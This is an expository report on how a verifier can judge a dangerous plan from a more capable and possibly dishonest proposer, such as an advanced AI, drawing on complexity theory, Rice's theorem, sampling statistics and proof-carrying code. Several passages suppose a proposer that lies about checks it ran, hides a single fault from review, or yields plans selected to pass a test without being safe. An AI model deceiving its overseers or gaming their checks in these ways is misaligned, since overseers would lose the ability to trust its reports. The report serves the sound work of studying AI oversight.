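# How to verify a dangerous plan from a more capable party when you cannot simulate it

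## The problem: approving a plan whose consequences you cannot compute

People often have to approve plans that they could not have made themselves. For example, a regulator licenses a reactor that none of its staff could design. Usually the approver can rely on other experts to redo the calculation, or on the good results of earlier plans of the same sort. The problem is harder when neither is available. A *proposer*, which has more computing power or more skill and may be mistaken or dishonest, puts forward a plan that could do great harm. The *verifier*, which may be a person, an institution or a weaker AI, must approve or refuse the plan but cannot simulate it. To *simulate* a plan is to compute its consequences step by step, using about as much computation as the proposer did.

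Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in an October 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they do not understand it, in which case they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Christiano was discussing how to train an AI, and he wanted to reward it for decisions whose merits people understand rather than for results that turn out well. Waiting for the results is even worse when the possible harm is irreversible, because people would discover the mistake only after the harm was done. Christiano also expected the problem to arise early, because an AI can be far ahead of people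 in one field while behind them in many others.

People already approve plans that AI systems write, mostly under easier conditions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plans and runs experiments on the Advanced Light Source, a working accelerator in Berkeley. The agent writes out a complete plan, and an operator must approve anything that changes the machine's settings before it runs. A wrong magnet setting can damage hardware or interrupt dozens of experiments, but an operator can read the plan in the demonstration line by line. It moves a set of magnets through 30 positions and back while measuring the beam. In the automated laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), one click approves a whole campaign. A panel lists the samples the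 agent may touch, the objective, the budget and the method, and after approval the agent runs within those limits without asking again. In Christiano's case, a person must still approve the plan, but reading it doesn't help them decide.

### What the verifier lacks

Verifiers fail to evaluate plans for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one is often no help with another.

Sometimes the verifier knows the rules and has the data, but lacks the **compute** to get the right answer in the time available. Chess is an example. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control* (2024) recounts Claude Shannon's 1950 argument that an exact search to the end of every game would in principle settle whether the starting position is a win, a loss or a draw, but that probably nobody will ever know the answer. Several methods in the following sections replace the long computation with a short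 one: a machine-checkable proof, a series of questions to the proposer, or an estimate deduced from the structure of the calculation.

A verifier with plenty of compute may still lack information that it cannot get by calculation. The proposer may have measured how a new alloy behaves under radiation, or may know of a flaw in its own design and not disclose it. The verifier can try to learn such facts from an independent measurement, a rival system with a reason to disclose them, or an examination of the proposer's internal state. The last approach is part of what researchers call the informed oversight problem, the task of judging an agent that knows more about its own action than its overseer does.

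Lacking the concepts needed to understand a plan is the most awkward limitation. Christiano imagined a clever judge, practised at weighing arguments, who knows no calculus and must decide between two quantum physicists disputing the result of an experiment. The judge will not learn quantum mechanics during the hearing but still has to rule correctly. Christiano could picture this working but called the prospect "incredibly intimidating".

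A little evidence suggests that a missing concept can sometimes be taught. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the internal representations of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned without human games, for ideas absent from human play. In one position, most players would press the attack on the enemy king with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only one that keeps the advantage. The researchers gave such puzzles to four leading grandmasters, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again on new positions. All four improved, one of them barely, with scores rising from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44, according to the preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the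 Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. But these were some of the best players alive, learning refinements of a game they had mastered, a much smaller step than teaching a safety board a new branch of physics.

Debate between two capable systems is meant to get a correct ruling from a judge who never learns the concepts they use. A formal proof avoids this difficulty because the program that checks it needs only the rules of inference, but someone must still understand the statement it proves. The verifier can cap the harm and price the remaining risk whichever kind of shortfall it has. The accelerator in Christiano's example probably involves every kind at once.

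### Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, states the idea behind the rejection: in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. So in building a player stronger than themselves, Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to predict its exact moves.

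A reader's comment under that entry objects that one could predict every move Deep Blue makes by executing its program by hand, on paper. That is true, and it shows that the difference between the players in chess is one of compute. Vinge's principle limits what a verifier can predict with the compute it has, but it does not make the stronger player's moves unknowable. The principle also does not apply to a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where the weaker player already knows perfect play.

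You can know a good deal about a game's result without knowing the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. In the entry's example, you write down your probabilities for Deep Blue's next move at each turn, and an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder picked by chance, but one from Deep Blue is probably a strong move that you failed to see, in which case you should lower your estimate of your chance of winning.

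Deep Blue's programmers relied on this kind of abstract knowledge when they let it play. They could not foresee its moves or the replies, but they knew how it searched through possible games and concluded from this that it was trying to win (Yudkowsky, *Vingean reflection*, 2016). Making such reasoning rigorous has proved difficult. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, argues that the usual model of a rational agent, one that maximises expected utility, fails to capture it. Fallenstein and Soares instead studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their smarter successors, though they doubted that any real agent would act on proofs alone.

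A verifier might therefore be able to trust the result without following the plan, but only if it knows the planner's goal. In *Belief in Intelligence* (October 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident of arriving. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. A verifier can infer a chess player's goal from the rules and the occasion, but it has no comparable way to know what the designer of an accelerator wants.

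A little algebra shows how much rides on this. Let *g* be the verifier's probability that the proposer really aims at a safe accelerator, *a* the probability that the design is safe if it does, and *b* the probability that the design is safe if it does not. Then

$$P(\text{safe}) = g\,a + (1-g)\,b.$$

Greater skill pushes *a* towards 1, but if the proposer wants the disaster, it also pushes *b* towards 0, and the total approaches *g*. A verifier who is 90 percent sure of the proposer's goal then ends up about 90 percent sure of safety, however brilliant the proposer is. An indifferent proposer falls somewhere between these cases, depending on whether safety interferes with what it does want. Surprising moves, such as an odd component in the design, are likewise reassuring from a brilliant ally but alarming from a brilliant enemy.

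One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that there is nothing strange about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees though nobody can predict when the heating will come on, and Kasparov's record is reason enough to expect him to win. Track records are evidence of both skill and purpose, but they are weaker evidence here, because the record consists of plans that were safe to try, and a dishonest proposer has every reason to behave well on those. A well-meaning proposer may also not know a fact the plan depends on, just as a friend who wants you to catch your flight may not know that the bridge is closed.

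### Four ideas from the theory of computation

If the verifier cannot trust the proposer's goals, it has to learn something by checking the plan, and complexity theory provides a vocabulary for checking. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes the field as the study of the resources, such as time, space and randomness, needed to solve computational problems.

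*Running time* is the number of elementary steps a computation takes, normally given as a function of input size. How fast it grows matters most. When an input goes from 20 items to 40, a method that takes *n*² steps goes from 400 steps to 1,600, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from about a million to about a trillion.

Some problems have solutions that are quick to check even though nobody knows a quick way to find them. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 10,403, but only one multiplication to check that 101 × 103 works. Engineering has rough counterparts. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used about 1.5 million CPU-hours to find 50 detector designs that beat an optimised version of the best human one, but scoring any single design took only a run of an open-source simulator.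 They scored each design at 100 frequencies because with fewer, the search often found pathological solutions, presumably designs that did well at the sampled frequencies and badly in between.

A problem is *undecidable* if no program gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Chess is decidable because it is finite, although it is enormous. More hardware helps a verifier with problems that are too slow to compute, but it does not remove the limits that undecidability places on checking.

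An *untrusted prover* is a party that supplies evidence for a claim and can supply anything, including clever falsehoods. The verifier's procedure must work without assuming that the prover is honest. The proposer is the untrusted prover throughout this report.

### A trillion cases and a million steps

One invented example illustrates most of the methods. The proposer's accelerator has 40 two-valued conditions, such as whether a magnet is at full or reduced field and whether a valve is open or shut. Together they make 2⁴⁰ cases, or 1,099,511,627,776. One step of computation checks one case and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The proposer reports that it checked all 2⁴⁰ cases and that every one returned "safe". The verifier can run only 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. At one step a second, those steps would take twelve days, while checking every case would take nearly 35,000 years.

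The verifier can therefore check about one case in a million. If it picks cases at random and exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ is disastrous, it has about one chance in a million of finding it. Roughly 727,000 cases would have to be disastrous for the verifier to have an even chance of finding at least one. The proposer could prove that the design is dangerous by naming one bad case, which the verifier could confirm in a single step, but no single case can prove that the design is safe.

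The proposer's report may be false because the proposer never ran the sweep, because a bug skipped some cases, or because the proposer found a bad case and lied. Even a perfect sweep can give the wrong answer if the model behind it leaves out the physics that matters, and a verifier that could run 2⁴⁰ steps itself would reproduce the mistake.

### Two ways to be wrong

The verifier can err by approving a disastrous plan or by refusing a beneficial one. In the example, the first error means that somebody builds the machine and operates it in one of the bad cases. An interruption to the beam at the Advanced Light Source stops experiments for at least half an hour and perhaps several hours, after which they resume. The plans at issue here may leave nobody able to resume anything, and no later success could make up for that.

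The loss from refusing a good plan is harder to see, because the machine is never built. The gravitational-wave designs are a rare case where that loss is visible. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari recalls that the first outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". He says that if his students had brought him one cleaned-up design, he would have told them it was ridiculous. It took months to work out why that design was good. An extra three-kilometre ring circulates the light before it reaches the detector, probably exploiting a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had tried. Adhikari thinks LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if it had used the idea from the start. The physicists could check the design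 in a simulator before they understood it, and a mistake would have wasted only money and observing time. A verifier facing Christiano's accelerator has no such simulator, and a mistake could do worse than waste money and time.

A verifier that refuses every plan it cannot follow also gives up all such plans, not just one machine. Christiano thinks developers cannot simply take things slowly, because others will not, and those who move faster gain more of the world's resources. By that reasoning, if a cautious verifier refuses a plan, a less cautious one may approve it elsewhere.

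A verifier can avoid approving a disaster by refusing every plan, or avoid refusing a benefit by approving every plan, without needing its million steps. Keeping both errors rare at once is harder. Complexity theorists call the two requirements *soundness* and *completeness*. A procedure has soundness if it accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability, and completeness if it accepts a true claim from an honest proposer.

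## Sorting the safety claim: what a checker can and cannot settle

Some safety claims cannot have a checking procedure that is both sound and complete, so the verifier should find out what kind of claim "this plan is safe" is before choosing a method. The claim that none of the accelerator's 2⁴⁰ cases is disastrous covers a finite number of cases, so enough computation would settle it. If the plan is a program with no limit on its running time, or a machine controlled by such a program, even unlimited computing power may not settle whether the plan is safe.

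### A plan that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

A plan might try candidate solutions to a puzzle one after another and take a forbidden action only if it finds one that works. If the puzzle has no solution, the search never ends and the plan does no harm. Anyone who certifies the plan as safe has therefore also shown that the puzzle has no solution.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example only a few lines long. The program must not open a vault. It checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the vault if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸ or proved the conjecture. A programmer can therefore understand every line of the program and still not know whether it is safe. Testing doesn't help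 much either. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, and it passed two million without opening the vault. At step 1,001, the same test caught a control program that looked for a square of at least one million.

A puzzle that is open today may be solved later. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in September 2026 the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. If the program opened the vault only on a counterexample to this weaker statement, a verifier could now certify it. A verifier could also certify a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can restate as a claim that a computer can test one whole number at a time. Nobody could have certified that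 program until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, far longer than the program it certifies, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

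No verifier can always tell safe plans from unsafe ones. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether other programs will halt. If a program D could do this, someone could write a program G that takes the text of a program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G then loops forever if D's answer is "halts" and stops if D's answer is "loops". When G runs on its own text, D's answer about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist. A verifier that was always right about safety could be used as D, because anyone could find out whether a program halts by submitting the plan "run this program, then open the vault". If opening the vault is the only dangerous step, that plan is unsafe exactly when the program halts.

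### Arbitrary programs and one particular plan

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Harms people" is one of these properties, if it can be defined.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than any human. Their program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program in isolation and, if that program halts, runs a routine that harms people. A perfect test for harm would therefore also solve the halting problem. To apply this result to a real machine, they assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any program and that the state of the world could supply any input. They concluded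 that no algorithm can contain every such machine, and that in the best case some small error rate remains. They knew that engineers prove things about restricted programs, such as train scheduling systems, but thought a machine restricted in this way would be useless against epidemics or climate change.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that nobody has to judge arbitrary programs. It draws a comparison with geometry, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. The paper adds that engineers could build a capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, but concedes that a program may be predictable in principle and still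 surprise everyone in practice.

CSER is right about the main point. A verifier has one plan to check, and for a single plan the question "is it safe?" is never undecidable in the technical sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which program that is. How far the objection helps depends on the plan. A magnet layout does not execute subroutines, but a proposal to switch on a general-purpose AI and let it write its own software comes much closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed. For that kind of proposal, the restriction to well-behaved programs holds only if the proposer has kept to it.

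Even a single safe plan can be impossible for a particular verifier to approve. Suppose the verifier accepts only proofs in a fixed system of mathematical rules, and the plan is to search for a contradiction in those rules and open the vault if the search finds one. If the rules are consistent, the vault stays shut and the plan is safe. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind, if strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency, so the verifier will never see an acceptable proof that the plan is safe. It could adopt stronger rules, but a new plan would then pose the same problem.

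### What finite evidence can confirm

A verifier could collect evidence instead of trying to judge every plan. Pérez-Acle asks what such evidence can settle for a gatekeeper that reads a program and must decide whether it may run. The evidence is a *certificate*, a finite piece of data that a mechanical check can accept or reject. The check must always finish, though the search for a certificate may go on forever. A category of programs is *confirmable* if every member has a certificate and no non-member does. The gatekeeper would like two exact rulebooks, one that confirms every permitted program and one that confirms every forbidden one.

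For the rule "never open the vault", write *B(p,t)* for "program *p* opens the vault within *t* steps". Then

$$p \text{ is safe} \iff \text{for every } t,\ \text{not } B(p,t).$$

A single number can certify that a program violates a prohibition: the step at which the violation happens. If the program opens the vault at step 5,000, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running it for 5,000 steps. No comparable kind of certificate can confirm compliance for every safe program, because it would have to show, for every insoluble puzzle, that the search never ends.

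Pérez-Acle shows that confidentiality is harder to check. A program receives a secret bit and publishes a sequence of values, which must be the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. If one run publishes a 3 where the other publishes a 7, the program clearly leaks. But suppose one run has published ten values and the other nine. The slower run may catch up, or it may never publish again, which would reveal the secret. The gatekeeper cannot always tell which by watching for a finite time, and two runs that have matched so far may differ later. So the gatekeeper can't confirm every leaky program or every secure one.

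The third rule requires the program to answer every request eventually:

$$p \text{ is responsive} \iff \text{for every request } n \text{ there is a } t \text{ such that } p \text{ answers } n \text{ within } t \text{ steps}.$$

Again, a checker can confirm neither that a program will always respond nor that it will fail to. Suppose a program handles request number *n* by searching for a puzzle's solution for *n* steps, then answers if it has found nothing and hangs if it has found one. It is responsive exactly when the puzzle has no solution, but it may answer the first billion requests even if a solution exists. A program that answers only after solving the puzzle fails exactly when there is no solution, and a checker watching it can't distinguish that failure from slowness.

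One principle covers all three rules. Evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category of behaviour only if every program in that category produces some finite record of visible behaviour that proves it belongs, and a machine can list the records that count as proof. "Has opened the vault" meets this condition because nothing the program does later can undo it, but "will never open the vault" does not, because the program could always open it later. A category that includes the program that does nothing also fails, unless it includes every program, because a program that has been silent so far may be about to act. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements, where possible, about things the plan must visibly do first. A gatekeeper can confirm that a program publishes a signed attestation before it acts, or calls an audit routine on its first input. For the accelerator, the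 requirement might be a complete self-test before the beam starts. However, a program that publishes its attestation and then causes a disaster still meets the requirement.

Adding rules to a sound checker still leaves some safe programs unapproved. For any sound checker, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that checker's rules, and opens the vault only if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would open the vault, and the checker would have approved an unsafe program. Since the checker is sound, there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the program is safe but unapproved. Adding this program to the approved list produces a new checker, which fails to approve another safe program. Each such program is about as long as its checker plus a fixed amount of extra code. Pérez-Acle built them for four simple checkers of 64 to 409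 characters, and the extra code came to about 940 characters each time.

### What a time limit changes

Real machines don't run forever, and a limit on running time makes every one of these questions decidable. If a program may run for at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for *T* steps and observe what it does. A verifier that cannot run *T* steps would need a check that gets the answer sooner by reading the code, and such a check may not exist.

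Pérez-Acle proves that no check can do so on every program. The proof is Turing's argument with a time limit added. For any checker that is supposed to always be right, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program opens the vault if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Either verdict is wrong if it comes early enough for the program to act on it within the *T* steps. To be right, the checker must therefore run until too little time is left for the program to act, which takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *T*. The program's text barely grows with *T*, because it needs only the checker's code and the number *T* itself.

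This applies to finite hardware too. A controller with 40 bits of state, including its place in the program, has 2⁴⁰ possible states. If it has not done the forbidden thing within 2⁴⁰ steps, it has repeated a state and will never do it, so the question is decidable. But a checker that is right about all such controllers needs on the order of 2⁴⁰ steps for some of them and, apart from a fixed allowance, slightly more memory than they have. A checker limited to 2²⁰ steps must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

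This theorem leaves room for the methods in later sections. It covers only checkers that give a correct answer for every program, so it allows a fast check that sometimes abstains. It also covers only checkers that work alone from the plan's text, so it does not rule out using evidence from the proposer, such as a proof or answers to random questions.

### Keeping a list that leaves some safe plans out

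A gatekeeper can do its job without classifying every program. Let *P* be the set of permitted programs, and let *O* be the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, because somebody is entitled to have them run. It needs a set *A* of programs to admit such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The list *A* then contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may include or omit any other safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that must always give a verdict can meet these obligations exactly when some such *A* is decidable. If it may leave a plan waiting, a confirmable *A* is enough. Leaving plans waiting suits a verifier of dangerous plans, because a machine awaiting approval stays unbuilt. But if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, *A* has to equal *P*, and the earlier impossibility returns.

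Engineers already work this way. The Linux kernel accepts certain extension programs only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe, and it rejects some harmless ones as a result. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, charges for every step, which limits how long each program can run.

The accelerator shows how much a restriction on designs can reduce the checking required. Suppose the verifier will consider only designs in which the 40 conditions fall into four groups of ten and no group affects what happens in another. Any disaster then has to originate within a single group. Each group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so the verifier can check the whole machine in 4,096 steps instead of a trillion. The verifier still has to establish that the groups are independent, which is a claim about the wiring and the physics. The restriction will also exclude some excellent designs.

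Pérez-Acle measured how many good plans a simple list rejects, using small complete models for which exact answers are available. Admitting only models with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states but 47.3 percent of those with five. For confidentiality, acceptance under the equally crude rule "publishes nothing" fell from 35.3 percent to 10.9 percent. A better list would accept more, since these models are finite and an exact list exists. But the trend suggests that a simple list may reject a larger share of good plans as the plans get larger.

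### Ordinary programs and hostile ones

The theorems describe worst cases but don't show how often they occur. To find out, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran each for a limited number of steps to see whether a short test gave the right verdict.

Only 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved almost at once. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2 percent of those of length 24. For the longest programs, the miss rate fell to 2.9 percent at 16 steps and 0.2 percent at 32. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer tests did not remove one confidentiality error, in which up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs failed because their two runs published the same endless sequence at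 different speeds and so never matched when the test stopped.

The results were different when the program was written to beat the checker. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of eight checkers and tested them at eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit on safety filters for language models. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful from harmless prompts or outputs for every model.

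Random instruction sequences are a poor stand-in for engineering plans, and Pérez-Acle warns that a different population would give different rates. A plan from a powerful optimiser probably falls somewhere between the two experiments. Strong selection for passing a test can concentrate a plan's faults where the test doesn't reach, even without any intent to deceive. The search for gravitational-wave detectors described earlier, for example, often found pathological designs when it scored them at too few frequencies. The comforting figures for random programs should therefore reassure a verifier only if the plan was never selected for passing a check like the verifier's own.

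### Is checking easier than finding?

Much of the hope for supervising more capable systems rests on the everyday observation that checking work is easier than doing it. Researchers disagree about how far this extends.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people get the intuition that checking is easier than solving from a biased sample. The sample is NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, but this doesn't show that checking is easier in general, because problems only count as NP if their solutions are easy to check. Wentworth gave halting as a counterexample outside NP. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program does.

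The halting example does not show that the verifier's task is hopeless, because the verifier has to judge only one plan and may decline it. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can send it back and wait for one that plainly halts. They can also ask for an argument along with the program, and refuse both if the argument is too hard to follow. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formally compares discovering true statements about a program with checking statements that someone supplies. It finds discovery harder, though a theorem like Rice's limits both.

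Sending plans back works only when the verifier knows it cannot follow them. Wentworth's argument is more persuasive about plans that look fine but aren't. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any flat map, stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw, and Kempe was not trying to hide it. A dishonest proposer can put all its effort into hiding one fault, and the verifier has to search the whole plan to find it.

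Defenders answer that a fault is usually easy to recognise once someone points it out. In a contest for writing innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, laypeople can apparently see the trick in many entries fairly quickly when shown where to look. A verifier can use this advantage if it has a second capable system to search for faults. But Pérez-Acle's asymmetry applies here too, because confirming a reported fault does not show that there are no others. A verifier that fixes each reported fault and asks again still needs a reason to believe the second system when it eventually reports no more.

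Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, June 2022) concerns plans strong enough to protect the world from other people's dangerous AI, so it does not depend on arbitrary programs. He argues that such a plan must use facts people do not know, or they could have made it themselves. Its effects also play out in a real world that nobody fully understands before anyone can tell whether they are good. If people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they have never heard of.

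Christiano replied the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that this was probably wrong and "clearly overconfident". He wrote that in virtually every domain of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. Supporters of this view say, for example, that recognising a good physics theory takes far less effort than inventing it, and that finding out whether a new computer chip works takes far less effort than designing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of the difference between his outlook and Christiano's comes from Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy.

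Both men are talking about single plans, so the distinction that answers the halting example does not settle which of them is right. Yudkowsky shows that people cannot foresee all the effects of a strong plan. But a verifier only has to know that certain effects will not occur. Without knowing everything a machine does, one can sometimes show that it never releases more than a given amount of energy. The air conditioner's medieval owner could check that it had no fire in it. But the verifier would really like to know that the plan will cause no disaster of any kind, which is a much broader claim than "no fire".

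In most of Christiano's examples, the checker can try the thing out. A buyer can run programs on a chip, and physicists can compare a theory with existing measurements. But the accelerator's approver cannot test its safety by switching it on. Christiano's view is most convincing for work such as a design tool or a piece of safety research, which people can test easily before anything depends on it. It is least convincing for an irreversible act whose only decisive test is to perform it. A proposer could make a plan for such an act more testable by breaking it into parts that people can test separately. The real disagreement is probably about how much of a dangerous plan can be broken up this way, which nobody has measured.

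### Sorting the accelerator's claims

"The accelerator is safe" combines different kinds of claims, and the verifier is better off separating them before asking for evidence. One is that the model contains no unsafe case. Another is that the model includes all the physics that matters. A third is that the control software will keep the machine within the cases the model covers.

For each claim, the verifier first needs an exact statement of what would count as failure. Writing one is often the hard part. Someone who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term interests cannot write down a test for it, and more computing power would not help them. The claim "harms nobody" also leaves failure undefined, whereas "the field in magnet 7 never exceeds 8 tesla" defines it exactly.

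If the statement is exact, the verifier next needs to know how many cases would fail if it were false. When a fraction *f* of the cases is bad, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a faulty design would fail in at least 1 percent of cases, 459 checks give a 99 percent chance of catching it. If the verifier can run only 2²⁰ checks and the design passes them all, the verifier can conclude, at the same 99 percent level, only that fewer than about 4.8 million of the 2⁴⁰ cases are bad. A design with ten bad cases and one with ten thousand would both very probably pass, although the second is a thousand times more dangerous if every case is equally likely to arise. To tell them apart, the verifier needs either a proof or an estimate that uses the structure of the design.

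| What the claim is open to | What the claim must be like | Example from the accelerator | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Exact, about a fully described model, with enough structure for a checkable argument | In all 2⁴⁰ modelled cases, the valve is shut whenever the magnet is at full field | Whether the real machine matches the model |
| Spot checks | Exact, and false only if failures are common | Fewer than 1 percent of the settings overheat a magnet | Rare failures, and any the proposer could hide from the sample |
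| Estimation only | Exact, but about failures too rare to sample and with no proof available | About ten of the 2⁴⁰ cases are unsafe, not ten thousand | Whether the assumptions behind the estimate hold |
| None of these | No exact statement of failure, or it depends on facts the verifier cannot obtain | The machine will cause no serious harm through physics nobody has thought of | Nearly everything, so the verifier must refuse, ask for a different plan, or limit the harm |

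## Asking for a proof that a machine can check

A verifier can ask the proposer to submit its reasoning with the plan, as a formal proof that a machine can check. Such a proof breaks the argument into steps so small that a simple program can test each one against a fixed list of rules. Checking the proof may be slow, but it requires neither the skill needed to find it nor trust in the proposer's honesty. The verifier must still say exactly what it wants proved, and must trust the rules and the program that applies them.

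### Code that arrives with its own proof

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a working system of this kind for an operating system's kernel, the program that has full control of a computer. Users' code runs faster inside the kernel, but faulty or malicious code there can corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called their solution proof-carrying code. It works like this:

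1. The verifier, here the kernel's designer, publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement that the program is safe, the rules a proof may use, and a precondition, which lists what the kernel guarantees when it starts the program.
2. The proposer writes a program, applies the procedure to get the statement, and finds a proof of it.
3. The proposer sends the program and the proof together.
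4. The kernel applies the procedure to the program it has received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting statement. If it does, the kernel runs the program without monitoring it.

The kernel computes the statement that must be proved, so a proposer can't pass the check by proving something else. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement will usually change and the proof will no longer match it. If the altered program still passes, it is still safe under the policy.

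In one example, the kernel keeps a table where each user has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program adds 1 to the data when the tag allows it. The kernel works backwards from the last instruction. Each read contributes the condition that its address is readable, and each write the condition that its address is writable. Simplified, the statement is

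$$\text{for all } a, m:\quad \text{Pre} \Rightarrow \big[\, rd(a) \wedge rd(a+8) \wedge (tag \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(a+8)) \,\big],$$

where *a* is the address of the tag, *m* is the content of memory, and *rd* and *wr* mean "readable" and "writable". The precondition guarantees just these facts, so the proof is short, yet it covers every possible address and every state of memory. The kernel checked it in 1.4 milliseconds. The checking program was about five pages of C, short enough for a suspicious user to write their own.

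Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network messages an application receives. They wrote four by hand in assembly language.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
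| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Finding each proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and the prover sometimes could not continue until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic. The filters ran about ten times faster than the usual kind, which an interpreter checks as they run. After 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

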